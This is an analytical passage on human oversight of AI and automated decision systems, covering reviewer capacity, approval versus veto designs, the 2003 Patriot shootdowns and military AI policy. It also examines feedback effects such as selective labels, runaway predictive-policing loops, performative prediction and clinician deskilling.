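One remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the model's output. This keeps their judgement independent and makes disagreements with the model visible. It also avoids anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees pulls their later judgement towards it. Fok and Weld report that explanations can also anchor people who see them before forming a view. Judging first takes more time, but it keeps people in practice at a skill they might otherwise lose.

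Answering before seeing the advice does not always prevent people from changing a right answer to a wrong one. Some participants in the Mars and aircraft experiments did so, even though they always answered first. None of these experiments included a group that saw the advice from the start, so they can't show how much answering first helped. In the Mars experiments, the improvement came from giving people the context in which to judge.

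Another proposal is to show users how uncertain the model is. Preece and colleagues recommend this to guard against over-reliance. According to the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggests displaying the probability of each output, as well as teaching users how the system reasons and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues compared experiments with and without confidence displays, and with and without explanations, and in neither case found a significant difference in how well the person and model performed together.

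A display that makes no difference on average can still help in some cases. In three tasks in Fok and Weld's table, people who saw a recommendation and a confidence score did better than either people alone or the model alone. A confidence score can help only if the model is right less often when the score is low, and if the user knows what the score means.

Designers can also make people think harder before accepting an output, an approach called cognitive forcing. For example, the software might present evidence for and against several diagnoses instead of recommending one, so the doctor must weigh them. Fok and Weld note that such methods can improve accuracy but also make decisions slower, demand more effort and leave users less satisfied. A ward that receives dozens of alerts per shift may be too busy to do this for every alert, but it could reserve the method for decisions that are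 hard to reverse.

A more radical change is to refer only selected cases to people instead of asking them to review everything. Suppose a model is right in 850 of 1,000 cases. It reports high confidence in 800 of the 1,000 and is right in 95% of those, which gives 760 right answers. It reports low confidence in the other 200 and is right in 45% of those, which gives 90. If a doctor decides the 200 low-confidence cases herself and is right in 75% of them, she gets 150 right, and the total rises to 910, or 91%. She examines a fifth of the cases and raises accuracy by six percentage points, compared with a quarter of a point for the reviewer who checked all of them.

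The gain depends on her being more accurate than the model on the cases that are hard for it. If the scans are blurred, for instance, she may find them just as hard, and at 50% accuracy she would raise the total only to 860. The evidence for dividing work this way is also limited. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. The pairs slightly outperformed the better of the two working alone (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87.

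Referral also means that no person checks the model's high-confidence answers. In the example, 40 of these 800 answers are wrong. A hospital that uses such a system would need another way to find these errors, such as having doctors assess a random sample of the high-confidence cases without seeing the model's answers.

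## Acting: the time, authority and means to stop a wrong decision

A doctor accepts a sepsis alert at 2 p.m. and orders an antibiotic related to penicillin. A pharmacist authorises the order, the hospital's software sends it to the ward's drug list, and a nurse gives the drug at 3 p.m. Each step can introduce an error or stop one. The pharmacist may spot a dangerous dose, and a cancelled order may stay on a printed list. Just before giving the drug, the nurse checks the patient's wristband and asks about allergies. These checks can catch a mistake in the doctor's decision or one made later, such as taking the drug to the wrong bed.

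Public bodies and armed forces both carry out decisions in steps. A caseworker approves ending a benefit, and software sends that night's payment list to the bank. A commander authorises a strike, a network carries the order, and a crew launches the weapon. Anyone who wants to stop the action has to intervene at a step that hasn't happened yet. If the caseworker corrects the record after the software has sent the list, the claimant still misses the payment.

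### What happens if nobody responds

Organisations can connect a model's recommendation to an action in three main ways. They differ most when the person responsible does nothing.

| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Main danger | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action needs approval | Nothing happens | A necessary action comes late or never | A doctor must sign an order for antibiotics |
| Action proceeds unless vetoed | The action goes ahead at a deadline | A wrong action goes ahead because nobody looked | An office suspends a claim after an hour unless a caseworker objects |
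| Action proceeds without review | The action goes ahead at once | Every wrong output takes effect | Software sends patients appointment reminders |

A caseworker who doesn't object to the suspension may agree with it or may be away from their desk. A veto system records both as the absence of an objection, so its log can't show how many cases anyone examined. An approval system records a click, which is better evidence that someone was present but doesn't show that they checked anything.

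To use a veto, a person must also have time to notice the recommendation, check it and transmit the objection before the action starts. If the action starts five minutes after the recommendation and a proper check takes six, even an expert who begins at once will finish too late.

US weapons policy has comparable categories. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, whereas an operator-supervised one can select targets itself while an operator watches and can halt it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely confuse such terms, and that this can lead to dangerous oversights in deployment. Someone who believes a weapon will wait for approval may not realise they have to intervene to stop it.

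### Reversibility and checking again

The safest default depends partly on whether anyone can undo the action. A doctor can cancel a blood test before the nurse draws the blood, but nobody can take back an injected drug. An office can restore a benefit and pay the arrears, but the claimant may have lost a home by then. Whether an action can be undone therefore depends on both the type of action and how soon someone notices the mistake.

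Staff can sometimes start with a step that is easier to undo. The office could ask the claimant for documents before stopping payments, and a military unit could keep tracking an unidentified vehicle before deciding whether to fire. These steps allow time for a check, but waiting can itself be dangerous, as with suspected sepsis.

A decision can also become wrong after someone makes it. Suppose that at 2:30 p.m. the patient's daughter tells a nurse that penicillin once made him stop breathing. The doctor's order was reasonable at 2 p.m., but it is dangerous at 3. Before staff take an action they can't reverse, they need to recheck any facts behind it that may have changed. They need to check against current information, since reopening the 2 p.m. record would only confirm the old decision.

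Rechecking is worth the delay, on average, when

p × c × H > D

where p is the chance that the action is now wrong, c is the chance that the recheck catches the error, H is the harm it would prevent, and D is the average cost of the delay. If 2% of actions have become wrong and a recheck catches half of them, one recheck in 100 prevents a wrong action. The recheck is then worthwhile if that harm is more than 100 times the cost of one delay. Asking about an allergy takes seconds and easily passes this test. Waiting an hour for a laboratory result may not.

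### When recommendations arrive faster than people can check them

Suppose a model produces 120 recommendations an hour for three reviewers. Together, the reviewers have 180 minutes per hour, or 1.5 minutes for each recommendation. If a proper check takes six minutes, they can check 30 an hour, a quarter of the recommendations.

The reviewers could spend 1.5 minutes on each recommendation, but the log would then show that a person had reviewed every one when nobody had properly checked any of them. If they take six minutes on each and actions need approval, the backlog grows by 90 an hour. A recommendation that arrives at the end of the first hour then waits three hours for review, by which time its data may be out of date. If actions instead proceed unless vetoed, 90 an hour take effect unchecked.

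If 10% of the recommendations are wrong, there are 12 errors an hour. The table shows how many would get a proper check under different remedies.

| Arrangement | Proper checks per hour | Errors that get a proper check |
|---|---|---|
| Three reviewers, cases chosen at random | 30 of 120 | 3 of 12 on average |
| Six reviewers, cases chosen at random | 60 of 120 | 6 of 12 on average |
| Twelve reviewers | 120 of 120 | 12 of 12 |
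| Three reviewers, with two-thirds of errors sorted into the riskiest quarter | 30 of 120 | 8 of 12 |
| Three reviewers, with the flow slowed to 30 an hour | 30 of 30 | 3 of 3 |

Twelve reviewers are enough only if they never pause and the work arrives evenly. If each can spend 45 minutes of every hour checking, the office needs 16. Extra reviewers can't catch a common-cause failure, such as a wrong record that they all read.

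Sorting takes fewer resources, but it depends on a good measure of risk. If the office ranks cases by the model's confidence, it will miss mistakes the model made with high confidence. It could also rank them by the harm a mistake would do, sending irreversible actions to reviewers first. In the example, sorting still leaves four errors an hour among the 90 unchecked recommendations, so the office has to decide whether those recommendations wait or proceed.

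Slowing the flow lets three reviewers check everything, but 120 recommendations then take four hours instead of one. An office looking for old overpayments can probably accept that delay, but a hospital deciding whom to treat for sepsis can't. Offices can also combine remedies by slowing the flow to 60 recommendations an hour and using six reviewers, who can check them all.

A single approval may also cover many outputs. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) describes an inspection model that is correct on 95% of images. As with the statements in a summary, the chance of at least one error grows with the number of outputs. If the errors are independent, it reaches 78.5% for an item that needs 30 images. A commander therefore needs more time to approve a plan assembled from 30 model outputs than to approve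 a single output.

### The Patriot accidents of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air defence system shows how a person can make the final decision and still have little chance of getting it right. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The system used rules that engineers had written, not a learned model, so the accidents are evidence about time, training and information rather than machine learning.

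On 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes several checks that could have prevented the launch. Some relied on identification friend or foe (IFF), in which equipment on an aircraft identifies it in reply to a radio signal.

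| Check | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| The Patriot computer's classification | Its broad criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the Tornado's descent matched them |
| Encrypted IFF | The battery's equipment worked, but a fault in the Tornado's equipment meant that it sent no reply |
| Unencrypted IFF | The battery had not loaded the codes |
| Contact with headquarters | The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so it relied on a radio relay through another battery |
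| The aircraft's crew | They did not know about the fault, so they could not use the procedure for flying without IFF |
| The Patriot crew | Their training stressed quick reactions and trust in the system, not identifying false alarms |

The inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the launch crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. A second look just before launch might therefore have saved the aircraft. But if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed the launch crew.

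Another IFF check might not have helped. The inquiry considered a power failure in the Tornado's IFF equipment the most likely reason the aircraft did not respond. If that failure affected both kinds of IFF, loading the missing codes would have made no difference. A voice link to someone who knew where friendly aircraft were flying would have depended less on that equipment.

US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crew had the authority and the ability to hold fire, but they had no reason to distrust the symbol on their screen and no quick way to find one.

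In the other accident, a crew shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, reviewed both shootdowns and a third incident in which a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery. It identified weak links between air defence systems, a largely automatic way of operating, and poor IFF performance, which training exercises had already revealed.

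That way of operating suited heavy missile attacks, but in 2003 the Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. About 60 Patriot units were deployed, and the board estimated that they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error could kill someone.

The error rate depends heavily on the denominator. The two shootdowns amount to one per 20,500 sorties, but they were also two of the 11 US Patriot engagements, or 18%, according to Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), a report for the Army Research Laboratory. A crew about to fire needs the second figure, for the same reason that a nurse with an alert needs its positive predictive value.

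Hawley traces the accidents to decisions made years earlier. As the army automated more of Patriot's functions, its crews changed from operators into supervisors, but designers gave little thought to which tasks the crews still had or whether they could do them. Operational tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this. It consisted mostly of routine drills, and the army often put inexperienced people in key positions.

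The board and Hawley both recommended giving operators more control. The board's full report called for training with confusing scenarios and surprises that crews had not been briefed on. The board also wanted the army to fix IFF and create safe corridors for returning aircraft, which would protect pilots without requiring crews to think faster. It judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because none of the nine ballistic missiles caused damage or loss of life to coalition forces.

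### Whether speed removes the check

Supporters of faster decision cycles argue that a force that observes and acts sooner can disrupt its opponent's plans or stop an attack before it lands. Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, criticises the emphasis on speed but accepts that a consistent advantage in speed could be decisive. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns about unpredictable behaviour in unfamiliar conditions. It also acknowledges a serious case for military AI, because AI can process information at a scale and speed that no human team can match.

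Automation can also free time for judgement. Suppose an intelligence team spends 60 minutes gathering material about a target and 20 minutes assessing it, and a model cuts the gathering to 10 minutes. The team can still take 80 minutes and spend 70 of them on assessment, or it can finish in 30 minutes and spend the same 20 on assessment as before. If the commander uses the saved time to request more targets, each decision may be no better.

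In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, Johnson (2022) doubts that armed forces will use the time for judgement. He cites research suggesting that automation bias, the tendency to defer to machines, is stronger when a task is demanding, stressful and under time pressure. He also draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of tightly coupled systems, in which one step follows another so quickly that people have little time to recover from a failure. If a false classification triggers a launch within a minute, people have less time to correct it than if it first goes to a headquarters for discussion.

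Johnson gives the example of a digital assistant, under development for NATO when he wrote, that would help decide which wounded people to treat first. When there are many casualties, a fast ranking could save lives. But Johnson asks whether soldiers would follow it even when they could see it was wrong. A medic who notices that a low-ranked patient has started bleeding heavily needs to be able to change the order immediately.

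Johnson goes further and argues that AI can't effectively or reliably complement people's understanding of a strategic environment. He supports this mainly with theory about war and complex systems, and doesn't compare how commanders perform with and without AI. His argument is more convincing as a warning about time pressure than as proof that AI can't help a commander.

Daniels adds that a force may do better to wait until its action will have the most effect than to decide early. It may also misjudge an opponent who thinks or decides differently. He cites a 2020 wargame by RAND, a US research organisation, in which machine speed led to faster escalation and machines responded less well than people to de-escalation signals. A wargame can reveal a possible danger, but not how often it would occur in a real crisis.

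The dispute reached Congress in September 2026, at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission. According to Military Times, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher in AI governance, said that AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. She questioned whether someone supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene in time. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that faster targeting can make it hard to establish whether anyone exercised real judgement before a strike.

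The commission opened with a case from Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004. Nick Ellison, an army squad leader, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison could see the people he might have killed, which the Patriot crew could not. One case can't show how often a pause prevents a mistake.

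Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another witness, cautioned against blaming AI for every problem. He said it can help people verify intelligence, detect changes in images and decide which incoming drones or missiles to stop first. A model that flags a new wall around a building, for example, gives a reviewer a reason to look again. Faster observation can therefore help people check a decision, but they have less time to do so when action follows a recommendation more quickly.

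Some threats leave no time for a six-minute check. People can still use their judgement beforehand by limiting where, when and against what a system may act. A Patriot unit might fire automatically at ballistic missiles during a heavy attack but need approval to fire at anything inside a corridor for friendly aircraft. Such limits work only if someone updates them when the situation changes.

### US policy on human judgement

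The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The department last updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive requires that the people in charge of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever it uses force, according to Military Times. Those who authorise or operate such weapons must also take appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement, according to Garamone's report for the department, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

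The word "appropriate" leaves room for different weapons and situations, but it sets no minimum time for a check. The directive covers weapon systems, whereas much of the concern at the hearing was about software that recommends targets to people. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would require changing the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon.

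The rule is due to change. On 5 June 2026, the president signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security. CSIS reports that the memorandum gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, and Military Times still cited the 2023 version when it covered the hearing that month. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum, which replaced one from the Biden administration, as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

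The department's AI strategies also favour speed. Military Times reports that the 2023 strategy listed "fast, precise and resilient kill chains" among its aims, and that the 2026 strategy calls for an "AI-first" force that redesigns its workflows and operational concepts around current AI. On 30 September, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. He argued that war was changing faster than the process that supports it, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

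Faster adoption and human judgement are compatible in principle, because a redesigned workflow could give reviewers better evidence and more time. But an order to speed up the whole process gives managers a measurable target, which "appropriate" judgement does not. The department could meet that target by shortening reviewers' checks unless it also measures how often they stop wrong recommendations.

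### More than an approval button

Campaigners and many researchers think people should have "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) applies the phrase to decisions about whom to target, what force to use and how to weigh expected harm to civilians. Stadelmann and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, say that a person's nominal presence or formal right of veto is not enough. The whole system, including its people and procedures, must respond to human reasons, and it must be possible to assign responsibility for the result. For example, if a commander decides to spare a building because children have entered it, the system must allow that decision to stop the strike.

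Mysyshyn said at the hearing, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." A person also needs enough information to recognise a mistake, time to check it, authority to refuse and a way to stop the action before it does harm. A junior officer who is formally allowed to reject a target, but expects punishment for causing a delay, has less authority in practice than the rules suggest.

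In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that people can intervene only if they can recognise when intervention is needed and have the power to carry it out. They warn that an organisation creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm they are unable to prevent. They would judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, which is a stricter standard than counting approvals.

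The conditions work like links in a chain. In a veto system,

share of wrong actions stopped = k × n × a × s

where k is the share of wrong recommendations that someone properly checks, n is the share of those that the checker recognises as wrong, a is the share of those that the checker tries to stop, and s is the share of these attempts that succeed in time. With three reviewers and 120 recommendations an hour, k is 25%. If n is 80%, a is 90% and s is 95%, the reviewers stop about 17% of the wrong actions, or two of the 12 each hour. A perfect stop button would raise this only to 18%. Checking every recommendation equally well would raise it to 68%.

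An organisation can estimate these shares by inserting known errors into a realistic exercise run at the normal pace of work. Mysyshyn wants tests to include realistic time pressure and to check whether operators can interrupt the system and whether investigators can trace its decisions. Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics, told the hearing that investigators may struggle to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation. A record of what the reviewer saw, and for how long, would at least help them judge whether the reviewer had a fair chance to object.

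People who can stop an action can't always correct the choices that led to it. Mysyshyn said that if people build a system on the assumption that certain demographic traits make someone a lawful target, AI will not correct that assumption. Feldstein made a similar point about commanders who decide in advance how much civilian harm they will accept. A reviewer who correctly checks each case against rules like these may still allow serious harm.

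Gaube and colleagues distinguish between real-time oversight of single outputs and systemic oversight, in which people watch results over many cases and change the model, the task or the organisation. The Patriot crew had a minute to decide whether to fire at the Tornado, and they could not rewrite the computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile in that time. The British inquiry thought those criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. Someone needed to make that change before the battery began operating.

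## Feedback: how actions change the data that later checks rely on

Suppose a ward's model flags a patient as high risk, a doctor treats him, and he goes home well. The record now pairs a high risk score with a good outcome. Someone monitoring the model may count the alert as false, and a developer retraining it may use the case as an example of a safe patient. Both could be mistaken, because the treatment may be why he stayed well.

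Outcomes feed back into the decision cycle through monitoring, in which staff compare the model's past outputs with what happened, and retraining, in which developers add recent cases and their outcomes to the training data and fit the model again. Outcomes can expose faults that monitoring the inputs for drift would miss, but they reflect what staff did as well as the patient's condition. Before using outcomes for either purpose, someone has to work out how much the cycle itself influenced them.

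### A correct forecast that looks wrong

Suppose a model flags 100 similar patients, each with a predicted 40% risk of deteriorating. The prediction is right, so 40 would deteriorate under ordinary care. Staff give all 100 extra treatment, which prevents half of those deteriorations.

| | Without the extra treatment | With it, as the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 40 | 20 |
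| Patients who stay well | 60 | 80 |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |

The model now looks half as good as it is, and its predictions appear to be 20 percentage points too high. A manager who sees only these figures might switch the model off, although it helped to prevent 20 deteriorations. Of the 80 patients who stayed well, 20 would have deteriorated without treatment and 60 would have stayed well anyway, but the record doesn't show which patients belong to which group.

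Retraining turns this misreading into a wrong prediction. The new model predicts a 20% risk for such patients. If the ward treats only patients with a predicted risk above 30%, staff stop treating this group, and 40 in every 100 deteriorate. The next retraining restores the 40% prediction, treatment resumes, and the recorded rate falls to 20% again. Each version fits its training data but mispredicts outcomes for the patients it is used on next.

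One model can also distort another model's data. If one model's alerts about kidney injury lead to treatment that prevents some deaths, a separate model that predicts death will appear to overestimate the risk for those patients. The second model's developers may find no fault in their own system, because the first model's alerts led to the change.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Every patient in the ward example has a recorded outcome, even though treatment changed some of those outcomes. In other settings, the decision determines whether any outcome can be recorded. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it lends the money, and a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if it releases them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. D’Amour (2025) writes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating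 a new system come from the decision system it is meant to improve.

The missing outcomes matter more because the people who made the earlier decisions usually chose cases for reasons that the record leaves out, rather than at random. Suppose 100 loan applicants have identical records. An officer interviews them and lends to the 40 who seem most reliable, of whom 4 default. Of the 60 she refuses, 18 would have defaulted. A model trained on the recorded outcomes predicts a 10% default rate for applicants like these. If the bank then replaces the officer with the model and lends to all 100, 22 default. Testing the model on held-out cases would not have revealed the error, because those cases would also have been applicants she approved.

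Selective labels can also hide the cases a model misses. Suppose a benefits office has 10,000 claims, and its model selects 1,000 for investigation. Investigators find fraud in 300, so the positive predictive value is 30%. Nobody investigates the other 9,000, so the office's records don't show how many of them are fraudulent. If 1% are, the model has caught 300 of 390 frauds, a sensitivity of 77%. If 5% are, it has caught 300 of 750, a sensitivity of 40%.

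Armed forces can face the same problem. A strike may destroy the evidence that would show whether a building held weapons, and a building that the force decided not to strike may never be inspected.

### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Missing outcomes leave a gap in the data. In a runaway feedback loop, decisions also fill the data with records that favour repeating them. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied this in software that uses past crime records to decide where to send police. Their model is an urn, a standard device in probability theory, and it works as follows:

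1. A city has two areas, A and B, and one police officer. The urn holds red balls for A and black balls for B, in proportion to the crimes on record.
2. Each day, someone draws a ball at random, and the officer patrols the matching area.
3. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to that area's true crime rate.
4. The drawn ball goes back. If the officer found a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in with it.

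The area that nobody visited can't gain a ball in the urn, even if a crime happened there. Ensign and colleagues wanted patrols to match each area's share of crime and asked whether the balls in the urn would reach that split.

If both areas have the same crime rate, patrols should split evenly. But the long-run share of red balls is random, and its distribution depends only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. If it held one of each, every final share between 0% and 100% is equally likely, so the software can't be relied on to reach an even split, however much data it collects.

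The result is more extreme if the rates differ slightly. Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, so that B should get 52.4% of patrols. If x is the current share of black balls, the chance that the next new ball is black is

11x ÷ [11x + 10(1 − x)]

The chance that the next new ball is black is larger than x, the current share of black balls, whenever both colours are present. When half the balls are black, for example, the next new ball is black 52.4% of the time. The black share therefore tends to rise, which sends more patrols to B. Ensign and colleagues prove that the process eventually settles on B alone, so a difference of one percentage point ends with no patrols in A.

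Residents also report crimes, and those reports don't depend on where the officer went. The reports weaken the feedback loop but don't remove it. If B has twice as much crime as A and the software gives equal weight to reported and discovered crimes, then under the paper's formula 73% of patrols go to B instead of the correct 67%.

Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with data from Oakland, California. One area had 609 recorded incidents and another had 7, a ratio of 87 to 1, but estimates of drug use from public health data put the true ratio at about 1.6 to 1. By that estimate, the first area should have received 61% of the patrols. When the simulation used only discovered crimes, it eventually sent every patrol there. An implementation of PredPol, a commercial policing product, also failed to settle at the right split in year-long simulations.

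The proposed correction changes only the data that go into the software. If police spend 90% of their days in area A and 10% in area B, the correction discards 90% of the crimes they discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. Suppose police have a 10% chance of discovering a crime on each day they spend in either area. Over 100 days, they find about nine crimes in A and one in B. After the correction, each area contributes an average of 0.9 crimes to the data. With this change, the urn model settled at the correct split, and PredPol's predictions fluctuated around it.

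The study is strong evidence that the mechanism can occur, but it doesn't measure how often it occurs in real cities. In the urn model, patrols don't deter crime, and discoveries and reports match the true crime rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that crime reports are skewed by area and type of crime, which may make their correction fail. No correction can recover information about an area that police have stopped visiting.

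### Forecasts that help to bring about the outcome

Acting on a correct forecast can make it look wrong, as it did on the ward, but acting on a forecast can also make it look better while harming the people it concerns. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) give the example of radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, a hospital decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest, using a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so withholding it harms these patients and makes the model's predictions of early death look more accurate.

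To see what happens to the accuracy figures, suppose the hospital has 100 patients with each kind of tumour and used to treat all of them.

| | All patients treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing: alive at six months | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Fast-growing: alive at six months | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| AUROC of the model | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Under the new policy, 20 more patients die, and the only benefit to those who needed treatment is that they avoid its side effects. The AUROC rises because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would conclude that the deployment succeeded. The example is hypothetical, but doctors do use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

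How to interpret a change in AUROC therefore depends on the treatment policy before and after deployment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work this out for a simple case, in which the hospital previously treated everyone or no one and the model divides patients into two groups.

| New policy | Treatment before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients at high risk of a bad outcome | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |
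| Treat patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat patients with a good predicted outcome | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

If a ward gave nobody extra treatment before it adopted an early warning score, the score belongs in the first row, where a fall in AUROC is a good sign. Real wards already treated some patients, and their models use many inputs, so the table can't show whether a particular deployment helped. It does show that withdrawing a model whenever its AUROC falls can remove a useful system. The researchers suggest that poor results, such as those for Epic's first sepsis model, may need to be reinterpreted with this in mind, although a low AUROC could equally mean that the model transferred badly to a new hospital.

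A calibration check, by contrast, would reveal a change in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicts 50% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 30% of those patients survive. But it would also flag the change on the ward, which was an improvement. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for the setting they study, that a model can be perfectly calibrated both before and after deployment only if it changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment made no difference. A hospital that wants a risk model to improve outcomes should therefore expect some miscalibration against the new data, and investigate its cause before correcting it.

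### Stable models and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) puts such effects into one mathematical framework. The paper calls predictions performative when they influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Ordinary training assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution. In performative prediction, the distribution depends on the model in use. If θ stands for the model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution of cases that results from acting on that model, and its performative risk is

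PR(θ) = average loss of model θ over cases from D(θ)

An optimal model has the lowest performative risk of any available model, meaning the lowest average loss on the data that the model itself produces. A model is stable if no other model has a lower average loss on the data that the stable model produced, so retraining on those data would return the same model. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes stability as optimality that the model's own data cannot refute. A different model might still do better on the different data that it would produce.

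Perdomo and colleagues' coin example, with numbers added, shows the difference. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast chance of heads is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises that frequency by 0.2 points.

| Model | Forecast of heads | Actual frequency | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, trained after forecasts of 50% | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
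| Stable model | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal model | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

Repeated retraining moves the forecast from 70% to 74%, then 74.8%, and on towards 75%, where it stops. The optimal model's forecast is six or seven points too high, but it pushes the coin further from 50%, which makes the coin easier to predict. The model is optimal only in the sense that it minimizes prediction error. If heads stood for a patient's death, it would cause more deaths than the stable model at 75%.

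Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges on a stable model under certain conditions, chiefly that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. Without those conditions, retraining may never settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that decision-makers often break this condition by acting on a threshold. The ward does this with its 30% threshold. Any forecast above 30% leads to treatment and a recorded rate of 20%, while any at or below 30% leads to a rate of 40%. No forecast for these patients is stable, so retraining alternates between forecasts of 20% and 40% indefinitely.

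The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that developers often aim for stability because it is easier to find and certify. The main methods need only repeated retraining. Under favourable conditions, stable models are close to optimal ones, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the only stable model has the highest possible performative risk. So when retraining stops changing a model, that is weak evidence that the model is good and no evidence that it benefits anyone.

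### What people learn from accepted advice

People also adjust to feedback. A doctor who dismisses an alert and later sees the patient collapse has a vivid reason to trust the next one. If she accepts a false alert, she treats a patient who was never in danger, and the treatment looks successful because he stays well. On the ward, she would see 80 of her 100 patients stay well, with no way to tell that 60 of them hadn't needed the treatment.

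A caseworker who accepts a recommendation to refuse a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Reviewers therefore tend to learn about only some of their mistakes, depending on the action they took. More experience of this kind may make them more confident without making them better at recognising wrong outputs.

People may also lose the skill they need to check a model's output. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for such a loss at four Polish centres in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the researchers could see how doctors worked without it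 once they were used to it.

Nineteen doctors took part, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%). In about three months afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 procedures performed without the software (22.4%). The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex (odds ratio 0.69). The researchers suspect that relying on the software made doctors less motivated and less focused when they worked without it.

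The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so changes over time other than a loss of skill could explain the results. In Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points to workload, since the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors were therefore busier, and their patients may have differed in ways that the adjustment missed. The largest falls came at the two centres with the highest starting rates, which could partly be a return to normal after unusually good months.

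On days with the software, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, which is also below the original 28.4%, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Both rates could have fallen because of a change in patients or workload, or because of a loss of attention that the software only partly made up for.

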